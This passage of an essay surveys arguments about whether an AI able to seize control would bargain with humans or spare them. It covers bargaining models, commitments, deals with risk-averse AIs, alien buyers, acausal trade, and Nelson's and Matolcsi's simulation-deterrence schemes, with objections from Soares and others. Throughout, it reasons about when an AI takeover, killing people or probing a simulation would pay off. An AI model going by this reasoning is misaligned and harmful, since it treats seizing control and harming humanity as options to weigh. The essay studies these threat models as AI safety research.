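That assumption is weaker than it looks. They ignore discounting because, they say, it would generally just increase the number of exchanges required. But if each exchange is worth 0.1% less to the AI than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000 in total, which is less than a successful ambush. A more patient AI is more peaceful here, unlike in Saklakov's model, where humans might shut the AI down at any step.

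A more serious problem is that the model fixes the prize for winning at 5,000 and then ends the game. A real winner could settle the galaxies, including any that it would otherwise have left to humans. If an AI could have everything by winning and 99% by trading, trade would be better only if it made the AI's share about 1% more valuable. People might well add that much while the AI still depended on human workers and power stations. They could hardly do so once it had billions of galaxies, because what one planet can contribute is roughly fixed, while 1% of all available resources grows with the size of the universe.

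Some evidence suggests that trade reduces conflict between humans. Salib and Goldstein cite research on Indian cities, which found less religious violence today where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These results are encouraging for the case of AIs that need people, but neither side in these studies could have replaced the other with copies of itself, as an AI might.

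### Promises that nobody can check

Even when trade is worth more than an ambush, each side has to trust the other. In Salib and Goldstein's model, if lasting trade would be worth 6,000 to an AI, the AI should trade only if it thinks humans are more likely to trade than to attack. If lasting trade would be worth 10,000, the AI should trade as long as it thinks the chance that humans will trade is more than one in six.

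Bargains over everything at once require much more trust. Take the AI with a 0.6 chance of winning a war that would destroy a tenth of everything. Suppose each side thinks the other has a 90% chance of keeping its word, and that a broken promise would leave the victim with nothing. The AI needs a promise of 0.54/0.9 = 0.6 of everything to match what it expects from war, and humans need 0.36/0.9 = 0.4. These add up to the whole, so no division is better than war for both. If war would destroy only a billionth of everything, each side would have to be almost certain that the other would keep its word for a deal to be better than war for both.

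Neither developers nor the AI would have much reason to trust the other to keep a deal. Developers can't yet read an AI's goals reliably enough to tell whether its promise is sincere, and an AI that planned to break its promise would make it just as readily. The AI would have to trust companies and governments whose leaders change. Developers also routinely test models with invented situations, so the AI might suspect that an offer of cooperation was another test.

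*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) suggests that an AI might be able to solve its half of the problem by changing its own goals. Suppose it promises Alice a reward for treating it well. She knows it will gain nothing by rewarding her afterwards, so she treats it badly. If the AI could visibly rewrite its goals so that it would hate to break the promise, she would believe it and treat it well, and the AI would be better off even by its original goals.

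An AI could gain trust by changing its goals only if people could see those goals, which they can't do at present, and knew that it couldn't change them back. Miller and his co-authors tell a story in which an AI changes its goals to reassure its programmers and later worries that its past self may have hidden a mechanism to restore the old ones. They add that an AI far more powerful than everyone else would have no reason to make such a change, since it wouldn't need anyone's trust.

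*A high-level model of AI bargaining* raises the possibility that advanced AIs could make credible commitments to each other in ways that humans can't. That might prevent wars between AIs, but it could also leave humans as the only party nobody needs to bargain with.

### Deals with weak AIs

Forethought's proposal to train AIs to be risk-averse and pay them for help with safety research depends on making deals while AIs are still weak. The bargaining model shows why the timing matters. Suppose a risk-averse AI values resources by their square root, so four galaxies are worth only twice as much to it as one. If war gives it a 0.6 chance of winning 90% of all resources, its expected utility is 0.6 × √0.9, or about 0.57. It would value a guaranteed 32.4% of all resources equally, since √0.324 is also about 0.57.

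The table compares this AI with one that values every galaxy equally. It assumes that war destroys a tenth of everything, that both sides keep their promises, and that humans value every galaxy equally.

| AI's chance of winning | Least it accepts if it values galaxies equally | Least it accepts if it is risk-averse | Most that humans would concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 0.9% | 19% |
| 60% | 54% | 32.4% | 64% |
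| 99% | 89.1% | 88.2% | 99.1% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% | 100% |

Risk aversion also makes up for some lack of trust. Suppose an AI with a 10% chance of winning thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that humans will keep their side of the deal. If it values every galaxy equally, it needs an offer of more than 36%, which is more than humans would concede. If it is risk-averse, an offer of 14.4% is enough.

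But risk aversion makes no difference to an AI that is certain to win. In the last row, such an AI settles for 90% only because a war would destroy the other 10%. If it could take over without damaging anything, it would want everything. An earlier deal wouldn't restrain it either, unless it had come to value keeping its word or feared someone other than humans.

Goldstein leaves such AIs out of his model, comparing a conflict with them to humans stepping on anthills. Salib and Goldstein say that AIs this powerful may need nothing from humans and risk nothing by destroying them, though they hope some superintelligences will be exceptions because of comparative advantage.

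Cooperation is therefore most likely with AIs roughly as powerful as humans, because they have something to lose. But these AIs also have the most reason to kill people in order to win. An AI that was sure to win would have no reason to share control with us and wouldn't need us alive.

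## Could aliens or simulators make sparing humans worthwhile?

An AI that needed nothing from people might still keep them alive if someone else would reward it for doing so. A universe large enough to be worth taking over may also hold other civilisations, and some might care what happened to the species that built the AI. Sparing humans would use such a small share of the AI's resources that even a small chance of a reward could make it worthwhile. The AI might one day meet the civilisations offering the reward, predict their behaviour without meeting them, or suspect that it was inside a simulation they were running.

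### Selling humans to aliens

Suppose the AI's probes reach an alien civilisation that wants some humans. The AI could trade them for matter or energy, but it would first have to preserve them, or recordings of their brains, for a very long time. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, thinks the nearest expanding civilisation is probably at least 100 million light years away, since one would already have claimed Earth if they were more common. Even if both sides expanded at nearly the speed of light, they would take about 50 million years to meet.

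Keeping people alive is worthwhile for the AI if the chance of finding a buyer, multiplied by what the buyer would offer, exceeds what the AI gives up. Delaying its expansion by a month to keep Earth habitable loses it about a quarter of a galaxy. If the chance of a sale were one in a thousand, the buyer would have to offer more than 250 galaxies. A much smaller offer would justify storing brain recordings, since the AI could do that without keeping Earth habitable. It would therefore keep people alive only if buyers offered far more for living people than for recordings.

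Soares expects oblivion after an AI takeover. If anything does follow, he thinks it is more likely to come from a sale to nearby aliens than from a rescue by distant well-wishers, and he doubts that most bidders would be our friends. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research gives a 5–10% chance that trade with aliens would lead an AI to spare humans. The commenter argues that the aliens would need a very specific kind of kindness, in which they were sad that humans were gone and were not consoled by a trillion happy beings elsewhere.

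### Trade without contact

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents that never interact, each acting on a prediction of what the other would do. Slate Star Codex explains it with the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The players sit in separate rooms and can't talk, but each has a perfect simulation of the other's brain. If each can see that the other will cooperate only with someone who cooperates in return, both have a reason to cooperate.

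One player could instead be a civilisation that kept control of its AI, and the other an AI that overthrew its makers and wants paperclips. The civilisation fills ten of its own planets with paperclips if it predicts that the AI will leave one planet to its makers. The AI never sees these paperclips, but if it wants paperclips to exist anywhere, it prefers ten planets of them elsewhere to one more of its own. The civilisation also gains if it values the makers' survival more than ten of its billions of planets.

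The two could be so far apart that light will never travel from one to the other. They could also be in different branches of reality if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, since it holds that every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch. A larger universe would contain more civilisations with resources to offer, but also more lost ones to save. How much each must give up depends on the ratio between the two groups, which size alone doesn't change.

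Sparing humans doesn't cause anyone to make paperclips in another galaxy, so an AI that counted only the effects of its actions would ignore the deal. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt describes simulations as a way to trade with such AIs. An AI that might be inside a simulation has an ordinary reason to please whoever is running the simulation.

### From Nelson to anthropic capture

Rolf Nelson proposed such a scheme on a mailing list in 2007. He imagined a rogue AI that wanted to complete a long calculation and would turn Earth into computers to do it. People could promise that if they ever had a friendly superintelligence, they would ask it to recreate this rogue AI with the same goals and observations. They would let the copy finish its calculation if it spared humanity, and switch it off early if it didn't. A real rogue AI that had read the promise couldn't tell whether it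 was the original or the copy, so it would have a reason to spare humanity.

Nelson noted on his blog, in *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), that the philosopher Adam Elga had discussed a similar plan in 2004, aimed at a human villain called Dr Evil. Elga concluded, with some discomfort, that a rational Dr Evil should let himself be deterred. Nelson suspected that Elga wouldn't give in if someone tried the plan on him.

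Nelson also listed ways an AI could be "deterrence-proof". It might destroy the world before it considered that it could be in a simulation. Its makers might program it to believe that its world was real. Its goals might concern only things outside any simulation, or include a rule against letting anyone manipulate it. He thought the plan was unlikely to succeed but still worth trying.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses the term "anthropic capture" for the idea that an AI may suspect it is in a simulation and try to do what the simulators will reward. *Message to Any Future AI* develops Nelson's version of this idea into a message to the AI, arguing that it is probably in a simulation that tests its benevolence, nested inside an unknown number of other simulations. An AI that believed this could never be sure that it had reached the real world.

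### Matolcsi's offer

Nelson's plan relied partly on the threat of shutdown. Matolcsi relies on a generous payment:

1. Humanity builds a superintelligence that shares its values and settles a large part of the universe.
2. It runs many simulations of societies about to build powerful AI. They are convincing enough to fool an AI that has only just become able to take over.
3. When an AI takes over in a simulation, the simulators watch what it does. They want it to stop anyone building another dangerous AI and otherwise to leave people unharmed. It must then change its own code so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years.
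4. If the AI does this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is real, the simulators give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harms people or starts testing its world first, the best it can expect is a computer to run on.

An AI that takes over the real world faces the same choice, without knowing that its world is real. If it makes the change, it can still conquer everything except Earth. It will probably become confident that it isn't in a simulation, because nobody would bother to simulate so much space, but by then it will have bound itself to leave Earth alone.

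Let s be the AI's estimate of the chance that it is in such a simulation. Let R be the reward it would get there, and C what it would give up by sparing humans in the real world. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, and places no value on simulated planets, it spares humans when

s × R > (1 − s) × C.

The left side is the expected reward and the right side is the expected sacrifice. If the reward is ten planets for giving up one, s has to be more than 1/11, or about 9%.

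If sparing humans delayed the AI by a year, it would lose about three galaxies, and ten planets would be far too small a reward. If each star in those galaxies had one planet, the AI would spare humans for ten planets only if it thought the chance that its world was real was below one in 30 billion. Matolcsi therefore suggests that the simulators work out how much each AI expects to lose through delay and give it significantly more. Allowing for aliens who might claim territory in the meantime, he estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one part in a hundred million of what it could reach. He thinks people could easily set aside one part in ten million for rewards, which would again make the reward ten times the sacrifice. If everyone now alive had an equal share of the universe, 80 people's shares would match that maximum loss, though the reward would have to be larger than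 the loss.

### Would the AI act on the offer?

Soares argued in an earlier essay that simulation arguments wouldn't save us. He thought an AI would see through any simulation that present-day humans could build. Matolcsi agrees, but the simulators he has in mind would have the resources of many galaxies. They could tamper with the AI's senses or, as a last resort, let life evolve on a real planet surrounded by a shell of fake stars.

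Soares also saw no particular reason for an AI to expect simulators to reward kindness to humans rather than something else. Matolcsi replies that the descendants of people like us would be among the most obvious candidates to simulate Earth at this moment in its history. But he accepts that an AI might ignore all possible simulators because it could think of so many, with such different wishes.

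An AI could also use the simulators' ethics to tell whether it is in a simulation. Matolcsi would refuse to create any being that would never be glad to have existed. An AI that found its life a constant misery could therefore conclude that its world was real and that it could safely kill everyone.

These are mostly disagreements about what simulators could do and would want. Other objections concern decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. One is about whether the number of simulations matters. Suppose a fraction q of civilisations keep control of their AI, and each of these runs N simulations. For every real AI that has taken over, there are then qN/(1 − q) simulated ones, and the condition above becomes

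q × N × R > (1 − q) × C.

The AI's incentive depends only on the total payment, N × R. A million simulations with a payment of ten planets each give it the same incentive as one simulation with a payment of ten million. Soares concludes that simulating an AI that cares about the universe beyond its own senses adds no incentive beyond the payment itself. Matolcsi accepts this for an ideal reasoner, but he thinks the first AI to take over might reason less abstractly, so it could matter to that AI that most AIs in its position are simulated.

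Lucius Bushnaq, an AI researcher, points out in the discussion under Matolcsi's post that an AI that had taken over could run its own simulations, in which young AIs ignored humans and suffered no penalty. If AIs usually win, they would have far more resources for this than humans. Matolcsi answers that the AI would also have to match what humans offer for being spared. An AI that values every planet equally wouldn't give up ten to gain one, whereas some people would give up ten to save Earth.

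Bushnaq still doubts that simulations can get humans more than the share they would get from ordinary bargaining, which is roughly proportional to their chance of winning. Greenblatt agrees, but thinks even a tiny share could stop an AI from killing people. He guesses that one part in a hundred million of the expected resources would be enough.

Soares expects a sensible AI to ignore threats, because an agent known to give in to them will receive more. He would count the scheme as a threat if the AI cares about the experiences of all its copies, since the scheme creates copies that do badly unless they obey. Matolcsi says it is a deal, because even an AI that refuses gets somewhere to live and should be glad the simulators created it.

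His terms for an AI that wants only to survive are harder to classify as a gift or a threat. If the AI creates a successor that shares human values and hands control to it, the simulators guarantee the AI's survival. If it only spares humans, they give it a 50% chance of survival. If it harms them unnecessarily, it gets at most a 25% chance. These terms are a gift compared with never having existed, but a threat compared with being left alone. Oliver Habryka worries that anyone who tried to fool young superintelligences would face retaliation from mature ones.

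### Can the winners afford it?

An AI that accepted all this reasoning would still need to believe that enough civilisations keep control of their AI. The table shows the total, C × (1 − q)/q, that each successful civilisation would have to provide for the AI to break even.

| Fraction that keep control | To save one planet | To make up for a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 1 planet | 3 galaxies |
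| 1% | 99 planets | 297 galaxies |
| One in a million | About a million planets | About 3 million galaxies |
| One in a billion | About a billion planets | About 3 billion galaxies |

A civilisation with 20 billion galaxies could provide any of these amounts, but the last would take about 15% of everything it had. If only one in ten billion succeeded, covering a year's delay would take more than the civilisation had.

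Soares thinks the true fraction could be much smaller among the branches of reality that split off from ours recently. Someone might see a 20% chance that humanity will succeed, but that doesn't mean 20% of branches succeed. Suppose you have a coin that has either two heads or two tails, and you don't know which. You should give heads a 50% chance, but a hundred tosses will all come up the same. Similarly, the problem of controlling AI may be either easy enough for people like us to solve in nearly every branch or too hard in nearly every branch. If success would take 75 lucky quantum coin tosses, the surviving branches could hardly buy a single star for the rest, even with all their matter. (2^75 is about 4 × 10^22, roughly the number of stars within reach.)

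Matolcsi doubts that the outcome is so fixed, because illness, war or a change of government could affect it. He and Greenblatt add that if 75 coin tosses' worth of luck made no difference, Soares's work on AI safety would be nearly pointless, since much less luck than that determines whether a particular researcher is ever born. Soares agrees that chance matters a lot over decades, because it changes who is born, but thinks the outcome could well be fixed over a few years.

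Offers to reward an AI for sparing humans could also come from branches that split off long ago, or from other species. Greenblatt compares this to insurance: civilisations that don't yet know whether they will succeed would all benefit if the successful ones rescued the others. He guesses that evolved life keeps control of about half of all resources, and thinks rescue would still be feasible if it kept only a thousandth. Soares replies that this insurance seems to require a lot of resources, because civilisations tend to fail for the same reasons. Civilisations less closely related to ours also have more failures to rescue and less reason to care about us in particular. All these fractions are guesses, because nobody has observed a civilisation either keep control of its resources or lose it to AI.

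One of Soares's objections was that survivors wouldn't know which AIs to reward, because one AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks. After a private discussion with Matolcsi, he accepted that this needn't prevent a deal. An AI that can't tell whether it is in a simulation should accept the offer even if the simulators have only a vague idea of which AIs really exist.

But Soares thinks the scheme amounts to selling humans to aliens. Suppose simulators hide from an AI and give it two stars for leaving one star to its makers. They could instead reveal themselves, buy the makers from the AI for one star and give the makers another to live on. Each party would end up with the same amount as before. Soares finds this version clearer because it draws attention to who is buying us and why.

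### Will the winners want to pay?

Soares guesses that a successful civilisation would prefer to use its resources at home, because one big universe could be more than twice as much fun as two small ones. Matolcsi answers that a small group could use its own share of the resources for the trade without everyone's agreement. He fears that once he is safe and has nothing to gain, he might decide the trade wasn't worth it, so he wants to commit to it now.

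Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory, doubts that he can make this commitment. He compares it to a child's vow to spend all their money on comic books if they ever become rich, which the adult would ignore. Matolcsi thinks a rich adult might well keep a promise to spend one hundred-millionth of their money on comic books. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research advises against making the commitment. He thinks acausal trade could be dangerous, and would promise only to think carefully about the argument once humanity has a friendly superintelligence.

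An AI deciding whether to spare us would need only a reasonable chance of being rewarded. Under the inequality, if there is a 50% chance that the winners will give the reward, they have to offer twice as much as they would if it were certain.

### A reserve or a recording

A deal that kept humanity alive might preserve little of what people value. Matolcsi asks for one planet out of the reachable universe. He would give the AI ten planets for leaving people alone, minus a deduction proportional to how many it killed while taking over. He would give two if only some people survived permanently in freedom, or if the AI killed everyone physically but ran conscious uploads of them. He would add up to ten for improvements to Earth, if the people living there didn't object.

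Other aliens or simulators might want human minds to continue somewhere but not care whether people went on living on Earth. The AI would then do better to record everyone and use the planet. Habryka expects something like this, with the AI quickly scanning people's brains so that it could use Earth as its starting base, and perhaps reviving them a few years later. He also isn't sure that he would give up resources to prevent extinction elsewhere. It seems much easier to him for a civilisation that had kept control of its AI to recreate Earth in its own territory.

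Buyers could make survival worse than death for humans. Soares notes that aliens might reshape people to suit their tastes. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt mentions that someone might even pay an AI to harm humans to carry out a threat, though he thinks it unlikely that anyone would care enough about such a powerless group.

None of these rewards would do much to protect people during the takeover itself. Matolcsi expects that an AI in a hurry would kill people if that made it more likely to win, even though the deaths would reduce its reward, because a few planets are negligible compared with the rest of the universe. He says it probably wouldn't bomb Papua New Guinea for no reason, but the offer wouldn't stop it from bombing the United States if that brought it closer to ruling the world.

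Habryka argues against relying on acausal trade mainly because the help it can provide depends on how many civilisations keep control of their AI. Those that do may be able to rescue some that don't, but the trade creates no resources for humans if none succeed. People who want to be rescued therefore have the same reason as everyone else to make success more common. Matolcsi agrees that people should try to prevent a takeover in the normal way. He offers his scheme as a reason to doubt that an AI takeover would have more than an 80% chance of killing literally everyone, but says that building an AI that escapes human control would still be "a really, really bad idea".
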